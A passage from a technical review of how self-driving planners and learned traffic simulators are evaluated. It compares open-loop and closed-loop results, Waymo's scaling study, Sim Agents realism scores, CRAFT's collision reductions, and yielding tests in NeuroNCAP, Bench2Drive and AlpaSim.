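Closed-loop rankings can also disagree with each other. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran five model configurations in six closed-loop environments and found that changing only the environment changed their ranking more than random variation could explain. A low correlation between an open-loop score and Bench2Drive results could therefore mean that the open-loop score is misleading or that Bench2Drive is an unusual test.

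### Beyond the end of the plan

We may be able to judge the next four seconds of driving fairly well from a four-second plan, but very little of the following minute. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BridgeSim* by taking planners trained on recordings and running them in closed-loop simulations of different lengths. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the planned path.

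They trace the gap to two causes. One is that simulated images look different from the training images, so the planner may fail to recognise lanes or vehicles. When the team changed only the images and kept the sequence of situations the same, the planned paths became much worse. A separate network that converted the planner's internal image data back to a more familiar form restored most of the lost performance.

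The other cause, which Zhao and colleagues consider the main one, is a mismatch of objectives. Suppose a planner outputs a path of $H$ steps, and the car carries out $k$ of them before planning again. Let $J_k$ be the total reward that the planner can expect from driving in this way, with later rewards discounted. Open-loop training treats the path as if the car would follow it to the end, so that $k=H$, and ignores how others will respond. The paper defines the resulting gap as

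$$\Delta=J_{k^*}(\pi_{\text{closed}})-J_{H}(\pi_{\text{open}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{closed}}$ is a planner trained for closed-loop driving, $\pi_{\text{open}}$ is one trained on recordings, and $k^*$ is the best number of steps to carry out before replanning.

This definition changes both the training and the replanning interval, so an engineer can't tell from a large $\Delta$ which one to fix. The category also covers compounding error and reactive traffic, which earlier authors treated as separate problems. Still, some of the gap can be avoided without new training. The team improved closed-loop results by up to 22% by combining the image correction with changes to how the planner scores candidate paths and when it replans.

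### Waymo's scaling study

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who studied one kind of model at different scales. They trained 84 versions, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on Waymo's 447,000 hours of driving. The versions fell into seven groups. Every version in a group had the same computing budget, and the largest budget was more than a hundred times the smallest.

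Within each group, some models were larger and others saw more training examples. The team fitted a curve to find the combination with the lowest loss. A tenfold increase in computing was best spent on a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. If $C$ is the amount of computing, the loss of these best models followed

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

with a negative $b$. The first term is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in $C$ shrinks it by the same percentage. $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing doesn't remove. The displacement errors fell along with the loss.

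For the closed-loop test, the models drove in 30-second simulations after the same brief planning training. The simulated traffic included both replayed recordings and road users trained by imitation.

At each step, as described earlier, the planner samples 128 possible paths and selects one. With $y_i$ for a path and $R=128$, it chooses the path with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\mathrm{ADE}(y_i,y_j)-\alpha\left(\mathrm{Progress}(y_i)-\frac{1}{R}\sum_j\mathrm{Progress}(y_j)\right)$$

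The first part is the path's average distance from all the samples, so a typical path does better than an unusual one. The second part rewards progress along the route, weighted by $\alpha$.

In a made-up example, the choice of $\alpha$ decides whether the car stops for a pedestrian. Suppose 100 of the 128 paths stop and 28 drive on. Paths of the same kind are on average 1 metre apart, paths of different kinds are 8 metres apart, and those that drive on get 16 metres further. A path that stops is then on average (100 × 1 + 28 × 8) / 128 = 2.5 metres from the others, and a path that drives on is 6.5 metres from them. With $\alpha=0$ the car stops. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.25, the extra progress outweighs the difference in average distance and the car drives on, even though the model's predictions are the same. If only 28 paths stopped and 100 drove on, the car would drive on even with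 $\alpha=0$, because the method discards rare paths whether they are reckless or cautious.

Models of different sizes might have different driving styles, and an overly cautious one could avoid collisions by making less progress. The team therefore calibrated assertiveness by tuning $\alpha$ separately for each model. They matched the ratio of scenes where the planner got much further than the human driver to scenes where it fell far behind, so that it was about the same for every model. They appear to have tuned $\alpha$ on the same scenes they used for the final results, but tuning only one number per model left little room for overfitting.

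A simulation counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision, made significantly more progress than the human driver or made significantly less. The number of failures, $\eta$, fell as computing increased, along a similar curve:

$$\eta(C)=a'C^{b'}+K_\eta$$

where $K_\eta$ is again a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing budgets is too small to establish that closed-loop results really follow a power law. The downward trend itself doesn't depend on the exact form of the curve. Within this family of models, those that predicted better also failed less often.

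### Did earlier studies compare models that were too different?

Baniodeh and colleagues say their results conflict with earlier ones because the earlier studies compared models with different architectures, sizes and training objectives. Any of these differences could affect driving without affecting prediction error in the same way.

A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. As the models in family A get larger, their displacement error falls from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.6 metres, and their failures fall from 30 to 25 to 20. In family B, error falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 metres, and failures fall from 50 to 45 to 40. Within each family, lower error goes with fewer failures. But the best model in family B has a lower error than every model in family A and fails more often than any of them. Displacement error could therefore help an engineer choose between versions of one model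 but mislead them when choosing between families.

This explanation fits the seven planners in CARLA. It also fits nuPlan, where the comparison included hand-written rules not designed to predict human paths. Waymo's study tested only one architecture, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to write that it showed the relationship does not hold between architectures. That was Waymo's interpretation of other people's results.

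The two measures can conflict even when the models share an architecture. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* reports results for two versions of PDM-Open's small network, both trained without route information, one with the car's past motion as an input and one without. Adding the past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. De Haan and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between networks that differed only in one extra input. In the comma.ai experiment, the model trained on recordings alone had the lowest error and was the worst at returning to its lane.

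In these cases, the lower error came from an extra clue or from staying close to human recordings. In Waymo's study, it came from more computing, which can improve both prediction and driving by helping the model represent the scene more accurately. The correlation between loss and failures therefore supports making such models larger, but it doesn't show that other ways of reducing the loss will improve driving.

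The fairest test of Waymo's explanation is to change only the scale and see whether others get the same result. Baniodeh and colleagues cite one supporting case, a 2024 study in which Zheng and colleagues trained models on up to 30,000 hours of driving. Performance improved with more data in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Bouzidi and colleagues found evidence against it when they tested three pairs of full-size and reduced models with two planners, giving six comparisons. The smaller model scored higher in three, equal in one and slightly lower in two, although it always had the larger error on the training datasets. But these were forecasting models, the differences in error were only 3 or 4 centimetres for two of the pairs, and 50 scenes are too few to detect a modest benefit.

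Codevilla and colleagues, using a single network design, found that more data didn't always help in CARLA either, perhaps because the extra hours were repetitive. Waymo's recordings come from several cities, and the team filtered them for variety. Zhao and colleagues, citing two other studies, write that open-loop gains from more data or more computing at test time don't reliably carry over to closed-loop driving.

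So Waymo's explanation probably accounts for much of the conflict, but keeping the architecture fixed is not enough if the inputs or the training method change. Scale seems to help only if the additional data contain something new.

### What Waymo's curve leaves unknown

Baniodeh and colleagues report all three kinds of failure as one total. Suppose a small model fails in 1,000 scenes, with too much progress in 450, too little in 450 and a collision in 100. A larger model fails in 600, with too much progress in 250, too little in 250 and a collision in 100. The larger model has 40% fewer failures but just as many collisions. The real collision count may have fallen faster or more slowly than the total, and the curve doesn't show which.

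Even a separate count of collisions wouldn't give a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the team chose the scenes to be interesting and varied. The average speed in Waymo's training data is about 12.5 miles per hour. At that speed, 10,000 simulations of 30 seconds each would cover only about 1,000 miles.

The progress conditions can catch some failures to give way. If the human driver waited for a stream of pedestrians and the planner pushed through, the planner may end up far enough ahead to fail. But if it cuts in front of one cyclist and gains two seconds, the difference may be too small to count. A planner can also fail for making too little progress if it waits for somebody the human didn't let through, even if waiting was the better choice. Like displacement error, this part of the test treats the human's decision as correct.

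The size of the floor is also uncertain, and it strongly affects how much further scaling could reduce failures. For example, two invented curves for the number of failures might both start at 1,000 and fall to 400 after a hundredfold increase in computing. At the tenfold mark, the curve with a floor of 200 would be at 600 and the curve with no floor would be at 632. It would be hard to tell them apart using measurements over that range. But after a millionfold increase, the first would be at about 212 failures and the second at 64.

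Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor in training loss comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic scene description their models receive. The unpredictability of human drivers may also contribute. The floor in failures could also arise because some scenes allow several reasonable choices, and a safe planner will sometimes choose differently from the human. The remaining failures may be harmless if most are of this kind, but a larger model will not remove them if they are collisions.

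## Do simulated road users trained by imitation behave safely?

Simulated road users that crash without provocation or stop for no reason can distort a planner's closed-loop score. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the two simplest simulation methods, log replay makes other drivers seem too aggressive and the Intelligent Driver Model makes them too accommodating. Imitation is supposed to produce behavior between the two.

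Good simulated traffic can include collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that real roads have distracted drivers, and that we should expect a poor planner to collide with simulated road users in some situations. Traffic that avoids every collision could therefore make a bad planner look good.

### Thirty-two futures and one recording

In the challenge, an entry receives a map and one second of a recorded scene. It must produce 32 versions of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, updating the scene ten times per simulated second from its own earlier outputs. Separate models must control the self-driving car and the other traffic, so that the traffic model could, in principle, work with a new version of the driving software.

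The recording contains only one future, so the score measures how probable that future is according to the 32 rollouts. For a cyclist's speed at a given moment, the software makes a histogram of the 32 simulated speeds. If 8 of them fall into the same bin as the recorded speed, the likelihood is 8/32 = 0.25. With $p_t$ for the likelihood at step $t$, the score for that feature over $T$ steps is

$$m=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

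This is a geometric mean, so likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.02 give 0.1 instead of 0.26.

The 2025 version combines ten features in a weighted average. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights and reports two models' results on each feature. SMART is a 7-million-parameter model that predicts the next token, where each token is a half-second piece of a path. SMART-R1 is the same model after further training, some of it with rewards.

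| Part | Feature | Weight | SMART | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed | 0.05 | 0.372 | 0.387 |
| Motion | Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.398 | 0.408 |
| Motion | Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.516 | 0.522 |
| Motion | Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Interaction | Time to collision (vehicles only) | 0.10 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
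| Map | Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| Map | Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| Map | Running a red light (vehicles only) | 0.05 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Realism score | | 1.00 | 0.7814 | 0.7858 |

The score measures gaps using the distance to the nearest road user and the time to collision, which together make up a fifth of it. The nearest road user can be in any direction, so the distance isn't specifically the gap to the vehicle ahead. No feature records who had the right of way.

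Each feature also compares the simulation with the recording, not with a safety threshold. If the recorded driver follows 6 metres behind another car, a simulated driver that stays 15 metres behind in all 32 rollouts loses points. Collisions are scored the same way, so if the recorded cyclist wasn't hit but the simulated one is hit in 2 of 32 rollouts, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is about 30/32, or 0.94.

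### How close are the leading models?

SMART-R1 was first on the leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it in 2025. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a slightly higher score, 0.7865, under the same protocol for a simulator trained only by imitation. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.3985 for road users that continue at constant velocity and 0.7145 for its own model. Most of the gap between its model and the leading ones comes from collisions and leaving the road, which the paper links to errors that build up over the 8-second simulation.

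Near the top, rank depends little on collisions. SMART-R1 leads SMART by 0.0044, but the collision feature contributes only 0.0004 of that. The feature for leaving the road contributes 0.0013, and the four motion features contribute 0.0018. Each contribution is the difference in the table multiplied by the feature's weight.

A perfect score of 1 isn't attainable either. In 2023, Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of the recording itself, which scored 0.722. The histograms pool each road user's values over time, so even an exact copy doesn't put all its probability in the right bin at every moment. Later scores use different features and weights, so they aren't comparable with that figure.

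### Counting every moving road user

In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) directly counted collisions and violations among all moving road users in about 880 scenes, 2% of Waymo's validation set. They tested SMART and CAT-K, a version of SMART that Zhang, Karkus and colleagues had trained further on its own rollouts.

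| | Scenes with a collision | Moving road users in a collision | Scenes with a vehicle off the road | Scenes with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5.2% | 0.56% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 15.1% | 3.13% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 3.41% | 19.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the 5.2% must be measurement error, because real drivers crash in far fewer than one in 19 eight-second scenes. The test counts a collision when the rectangles representing two road users overlap, and perception software estimated the positions and sizes of those rectangles. Wang and colleagues excluded stationary vehicles because detection noise and existing overlaps in the data would have distorted the counts, but the data for moving vehicles has some of the same noise. The test for leaving the road is also strict, since it counts any rectangle with one corner over the boundary.

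The traffic-light figure has a different problem, because it can count giving way as a violation. Wang and colleagues count a vehicle as a violator if it runs a red light or stays stopped when its direction has a green light. Some of the recorded violations are probably real, because people do run red lights or start late. But a driver who waits on green for a pedestrian to finish crossing, or for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning, could also be counted.

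If the simulations contain as much measurement error as the recordings, about 10% of SMART's scenes have a collision that this error doesn't explain, or roughly one such scene for every 80 seconds of simulated traffic. SMART and CAT-K differ by only about five scenes, so the difference may be due to chance.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also found frequent collisions in a separate test on 10,000 scenes. When SMART-type models controlled every road user, the collision rate fell from 11.9% with 10 minutes of human driving data to 7.7% with 30 hours and 6.1% with 52 days. The last drop, of 1.6 percentage points, took about 40 times as much data. A model that had learned mainly by driving among copies of itself had a collision rate of 0.2%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because the simulator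 and rules were different. For example, SMART's off-road rate in this test was above 50%.

### Errors during the rollout

Abnormal behaviour becomes more common as the rollout continues. Wang and colleagues found a clear increase over 9 seconds for CAT-K, even though its extra training is meant to limit compounding error.

An older experiment shows how strongly a model's own outputs can affect its performance. Montali and colleagues used Wayformer, a forecasting model, as a simulator and had each road user follow its most likely path. When the model made two predictions a second, its collision feature scored 0.870 and its off-road feature scored 0.866. At ten predictions a second, the scores fell to 0.449 and 0.305. The model was the same, but at the higher rate it had to continue from its own outputs five times as often. This fits the theoretical argument for carrying out several actions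 before predicting again.

Wang and colleagues ran CAT-K 32 times from each of 15,000 recorded scenes to see what goes wrong. They then labeled every half-second movement using an automatic set of rules, which marked about 13% as abnormal. In the training portion, 38% of the abnormal movements were collisions, 27% were unexplained stops, 15% were traffic-light violations and 12% were departures from the road. The rest were jittery movements and wrong-way driving.

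### Braking for something outside the recording

Wang and colleagues think many of these failures arise because the recording car's sensors miss things that other drivers react to. For example, a driver two cars ahead may brake for an obstacle that a lorry hides from the sensors. The recording then contains the braking but not the reason for it. A model trained on many such scenes learns that cars sometimes stop on a clear road, and it reproduces those stops in simulation, where there is no hidden obstacle.

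In one example, a recorded car slows down, probably for something ahead that the recording doesn't fully show, and disappears from the data after about 4 seconds. The car simulated with CAT-K copies this slowdown, then stops in the middle of the road with nobody in front of it.

The LEAD experiments described earlier give this explanation some support, because a planner drove better after its teacher stopped reacting to things the planner couldn't see. The problem could be worse in traffic simulation, because the recording car's sensors capture its own surroundings well but what other road users are reacting to much less well.

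But Wang and colleagues didn't directly test whether the partial view of the road was the cause. That would require training the same simulator twice, once on recordings with a complete view of the road and once with some road users hidden. An unexplained stop could also come from the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues found in CARLA. The partial view explains unnecessary braking better than collisions, which are more common.

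Their results also suggest that some collisions come from movements to which the model assigns low probability. At each step, CAT-K samples from a fixed number of its most probable tokens. Collisions occurred in 13.9% of scenes when it sampled from the top 16, 15.7% with the top 32, and 19.4% with the top 64. One would expect this pattern because cross-entropy only weakly penalizes inhuman actions.

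### Reweighting the candidate movements

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, leaves the simulator unchanged and adds a second network that evaluates the movements the simulator proposes. They trained this evaluator on the labeled rollouts to give each movement a score $R$ between 0 and 1, where a high score means reasonable behaviour. They also trained it on comparisons between better and worse rollouts of the same scene.

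At each step, the simulator proposes 32 candidate tokens for every road user. CRAFT tries each one, scores the scene that would result, and changes the token's probability $p(a)$ to

$$p'(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

with $\beta=2$. Testing every combination of everyone's tokens would take far too long. CRAFT therefore builds 32 possible next scenes, and in each one it judges a road user's token against the tokens sampled for the others.

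Suppose a simulated car has a 60% chance of driving on towards a pedestrian and a 40% chance of braking, and the evaluator scores driving on 0.1 and braking 0.9. These scores multiply the odds of braking by about five, which raises its probability to 77%. If braking had started at 1%, the same scores would raise it to only 5%. If braking isn't among the 32 candidates, CRAFT can't choose it. In one failed example, a car slowed unnaturally at a T-junction because the tokens for continuing through the turn were not among the candidates.

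CRAFT reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8% for CAT-K and from 15.1% to 11.9% for SMART. The share in the recordings was 5.2%, so CRAFT removed a little under half of CAT-K's excess. Traffic-light violations fell to 26.6% for CAT-K and 25.9% for SMART. The paper's summary gives reductions of 31.2% for collisions and 33.2% for violations, but the first figure is for CAT-K and the second is for SMART.

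These results should be read with caution because the evaluator learned from much the same rules that the test uses, which gave it an advantage on these measures. The results also depend on $\beta$. Collisions rose to 14.3% with $\beta=5$ and to 31.1% with $\beta=20$, the latter twice the rate without CRAFT. The evaluator's scores can correct the simulator a little, but they work badly when they dominate the choice.

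The rules also define an unexplained stop as one with no blocking vehicle ahead, no red light and no sharp turn. As written, this definition would include stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing. An evaluator trained on such labels could learn to discourage these stops, which are among the most important behaviours to simulate.

### Does the realism score reward the wrong behaviour?

Collisions fell, but so did CAT-K's realism score, from 0.7647 to 0.7189. Wang and colleagues argue that the score rewards similarity to the recording even where the recorded behaviour makes no sense in the simulated scene. In their example of the car that stops in the middle of the road, CAT-K scored 0.6120. CRAFT kept the car moving, which looks more sensible, but scored 0.5103.

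This explanation is convincing for that scene, but the overall results suggest a different one. The table compares CAT-K alone, CRAFT, and a simpler method in which CAT-K produces 64 complete rollouts and the labeling rules pick the best 32.

| | Scenes with a collision | Realism score | Average error over 32 rollouts | Error of the closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 0.7647 | 3.88 m | 1.99 m |
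| CAT-K with CRAFT | 10.8% | 0.7189 | 3.55 m | 3.34 m |
| CAT-K, best 32 of 64 | 12.8% | 0.7663 | 3.88 m | 1.95 m |

With CRAFT, the average rollout was closer to the recording than before, so the score can't have fallen simply because the rollouts moved away from it. But the rollouts became less varied. CAT-K's closest rollout was nearly 2 metres closer to the recording than its average one, while with CRAFT the difference was only 0.2 metres, which suggests that the 32 futures were almost the same.

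Rollouts that lack variety get a much lower realism score. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different rollouts from Wayformer scored 11% higher than 32 copies of its most likely one. CRAFT's score fell by only 6%, so a loss of variety could account for the whole drop. That loss would be a real defect in a simulator, because a planner should be tested against both drivers who yield and drivers who don't.

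Choosing the best 32 of 64 rollouts achieved more than half of CRAFT's reduction in collisions and slightly raised the realism score, so fewer collisions don't have to mean less realism. But Montali and colleagues warn that deleting rollouts after a collision may delete crashes caused by the planner being tested, which makes the planner look safer than it is.

The size of CRAFT's loss is also uncertain, because the published scores for CAT-K with CRAFT are inconsistent. Under the 2025 weights, its scores for motion, interaction and map features add up to 0.705, but its published total is 0.719. The same calculation gives the published totals for the unmodified models.

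Optimising for the realism score doesn't solve the problem either. In *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned CAT-K with rewards, and its score rose from 0.7687 to 0.7688. Their method still had collisions in 15.5% of scenes when all moving road users were counted.

### Beyond eight seconds

A planner's test drive may last for minutes, long enough for many of the original road users to leave and others to arrive. The official challenge leaves out anyone who enters after the start. In longer simulations, traffic therefore thins out unless the model also adds new road users.

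*Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (2025) reports that adding new road users during long simulations makes the traffic more realistic, but realism still declined gradually with every method it tested. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) simulated whole trips and found that the road users of an earlier model, which couldn't add or remove anyone, tended to come to a standstill. The newer model kept traffic flowing, but its road users collided and left the road more often than those of the earlier model or those that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. A low collision rate is therefore not enough to show that simulated traffic is good, because traffic that has stopped moving also has few collisions.

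More frequent replanning greatly reduced collisions for *SceneDiffuser++* but increased them for Wayformer. Replanning more often lets road users respond to each other sooner, but it also makes a model depend more on its own outputs. Which effect is larger seems to vary with the model.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) ran three simulators for 60 seconds. SUMO, which uses hand-written rules, had few collisions, and its vehicles rarely left the road. SMART, a learned simulator, also had few collisions, but its vehicles left the road more often than SUMO's. TrafficBots, an older learned simulator, did much worse on both measures. SMART's low collision rate suggests that its errors don't always grow out of control, although a collision rate for the whole minute doesn't show whether its vehicles gave way to others or just stayed clear of them.

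Measuring realism over such periods is difficult because there is no longer a recorded road user to compare with each simulated one. One alternative is to compare statistics pooled over many scenes. An early example was the evaluation of NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator that Yan, Zou and colleagues published in 2023. According to Montali and colleagues, it compared the distributions of vehicle speeds and of distances between vehicles. Pooled statistics can show whether simulated vehicles generally follow each other too closely, but they can hide errors that cancel out, such as gaps that are too short on motorways and too long in towns.

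Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, found that comparing each rollout with the whole dataset can give trivial models misleadingly high scores. This comparison also penalises rollouts on fast roads for not resembling the slow streets that make up most of the data. Xiao and colleagues instead cut a long simulation into short segments and compare each one with the most similar real scenes, which they find using a trained network.

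Their measure has a correlation of 0.83 with the standard 8-second metrics, compared with 0.74 for earlier long-simulation measures. This agreement can't establish that the traffic is safe, because the metrics don't measure giving way, and a simulator can rank near the top even when about 3% of its moving road users collide within 8 seconds.

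## Do imitation-trained planners give way when tested in simulation?

Some closed-loop tests stage one difficulty at a time or sort failures by cause, because an overall driving score doesn't show whether a planner lost points by cutting in front of a cyclist or by drifting off a bend. Planners do badly in many of these tests when another road user is in the way, though few directly score whether the planner gives way.

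### Staged near-crashes

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, includes tests in which a car will crash unless it brakes or steers. For *NeuroNCAP* (2025, first presented in 2024), Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues built similar situations from 14 nuScenes recordings. They trained a neural renderer on each recording to produce camera images from new positions and with vehicles moved around. They removed the other moving traffic and left one vehicle, either stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side, which the test car would hit in about four seconds if it didn't react. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

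The team tested UniAD and VAD, the two camera planners that had done well on nuScenes. After its network plans a path, UniAD normally applies a correction step that moves the planned positions away from where it predicts other road users will be. The team tested both planners with and without this step, which VAD normally lacks. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that keeps a constant speed and brakes if the planner's own perception detects something in the car's path less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

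| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with correction (standard form) | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, network only (standard form) | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's perception | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
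| Braking rule, VAD's perception | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |

In an open-loop test on the original 14 recordings, the two planners' three-second paths had collision rates of only 0.21% and 0.11%.

The stationary scenes are the clearest evidence against the planners. When the stopped vehicle was 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD detected it 97% of the time and VAD 100%. With the same information, the braking rule avoided over 90% of these collisions. So poor planning caused the collisions, as it did when Alpamayo-1.5 drove into obstacles it had detected. VAD's training included penalties for plans that conflicted with its own predictions, but their effect didn't carry over to these scenes.

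Braking alone can't prevent the head-on collisions, which is why the rule failed every time. But it can make a crash less severe, and the NeuroNCAP score takes this into account. With $v_i$ for the impact speed and $v_r$ for the impact speed if the car did nothing,

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if there is no collision}\\ 4\max(0,\,1-v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A planner that crashes still earns 2 points if it halves the impact speed. In the side scenes, the rule with UniAD's perception scored higher than UniAD's network, 1.43 to 1.26, even though the rule crashed every time and the network avoided a fifth of the collisions.

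The side scenes come closest to testing whether a planner gives way, but a car can also succeed in them by speeding past in front of the other vehicle. The other vehicle never reacts, and there are no pedestrians because the renderer can't show bodies that change shape.

Newer planners do better after training on dangerous scenes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generated scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses. It reports collision rates after training of 12.2% for SparseDrive and 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, which had crashed in nearly 40% of runs before. Head-on scenes remained the hardest. SparseDrive's improvement didn't show up in the open-loop nuScenes test, where its collision rate didn't change.

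A planner that brakes for everything would also pass most of the stationary scenes. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) addresses this problem with 356 pairs of Euro NCAP scenarios, each made up of a dangerous scene and a matching scene without the hazard. To pass a pair, the planner must avoid the collision in the first scene and not react needlessly in the second.

### Ten routes for giving way

Bench2Drive divides its routes into five driving skills and scores each skill by the percentage of its routes that the planner completes successfully (*BLUE*, 2026). In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) included only two situations under "give way", with five routes each. Either an oncoming vehicle intrudes into the car's lane on a bend, or an emergency vehicle needs to get past. Conflicts at junctions and with streams of traffic count as merging, so the merging score is the better guide to everyday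 yielding.

*Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) is the source of the scores below for the first four planners. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) is the source for Crisp-Drive, and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) is the source for TFv6.

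| Planner | Merging | Give way | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14.1% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| VAD | 8.1% | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| ORION | 25.0% | 30.0% | 78.3% |
| SimLingo | 54.0% | 53.3% | 88.3% |
| Crisp-Drive | 45.2% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| TFv6 | 72.5% | 40.0% | 91.7% |

TFv6, the planner from the LEAD experiments, has the best merging score here and an overall driving score of 94.7, but it succeeds on only 4 of the 10 give-way routes. It was trained to imitate a program, so its results don't show what a model would learn from human drivers.

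The highest recent give-way score is 70%, from *DriveMind* (2026), whose planner keeps track of what other drivers may intend to do. Without this tracking, it scored 30%. The difference is 4 routes out of 10, which could be due to chance. Two planners that each had a 50% chance of passing each route would differ by at least 4 routes about one time in nine.

A low score can also have a simpler cause than poor judgement. Some planners have no rear camera, so they can't see emergency vehicles approaching from behind. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) attributes earlier planners' failures here to the missing camera or to a lack of training data. Its own planner, BevAD, can see all round the car, but it learned to move out of the way only when the team enlarged the training set. It still had collisions when merging into traffic.

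Copying the expert's speed seems to be part of the problem for older planners. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues still used imitation for the path, but trained the planner to score possible speeds for collisions, red lights and stop signs. This raised VAD's merging score from 8.1% to 40.0% and its give-way score from 20% to 60%, and UniAD improved too. For TFv6, giving way improved by only one route, merging barely changed, and emergency braking fell from 91.7% to 75.0%. They attribute the difference to the experts, because UniAD and VAD had learned from one that chose inconsistent speeds in similar scenes, while TFv6's expert was consistent and therefore easier to copy.

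Bench2Drive's default controller makes the older scores harder to interpret, because it sometimes ignores the planner's steering and steers towards the next route point instead. When Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) turned this off on a 10-route subset in *Comfortably Stuck*, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. On the same routes, a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point scored 48.6, only slightly below both planners' scores with the default controller.

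*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested yielding more directly, at a crossing with a yield sign. The other vehicles' positions varied between tests, and the self-driving car either started from rest or approached at 4 metres per second. LMDrive, a planner built on a language model, drove through safely in only four of the test cases. Often both vehicles entered the crossing and blocked each other, and in three cases LMDrive started from rest and hit the arriving vehicle.

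### Seven planners in reconstructed streets

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, reconstructs real streets from recordings and renders what the cameras would see wherever the planner takes the car. NVIDIA used it for a driving challenge in 2026. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner that came third and compares it with six others on 433 scenes.

The planner makes ten decisions a second, with the other road users in log replay. It scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise, with $p$ for its progress as a fraction of the human driver's,

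$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{p}{0.8},\,1\right)$$

A car that gets at least 80% as far as the human driver receives full marks, so a planner can spend some time waiting for others without losing points. A car that gets 60% as far scores 0.75.

Lao Siji is based on openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which can keep its lane and follow another car but can't turn at junctions. Gao and colleagues added the route as an input and trained Lao Siji on human recordings, then on situations from its own driving in the simulator. The last three columns of the table count scenes. Zero scores that don't appear in either of the last two columns come from side contacts or from failures that the team couldn't classify.

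| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score | Scored zero | Left the road or route | At-fault front collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 0.119 | 349 | 236 | 65 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 | 189 | 50 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 | 127 | 36 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 | 140 | 55 |
| openpilot as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| openpilot after training on human recordings | – | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
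| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 | 29 | 31 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but fails in half of the AlpaSim scenes, while Lao Siji has a lower NAVSIM score and fails in 8%. The comparison isn't fair, because only Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in AlpaSim. Its rendered images were new to the other planners, and Gao and colleagues say that their results measure this unfamiliarity as much as the planners themselves.

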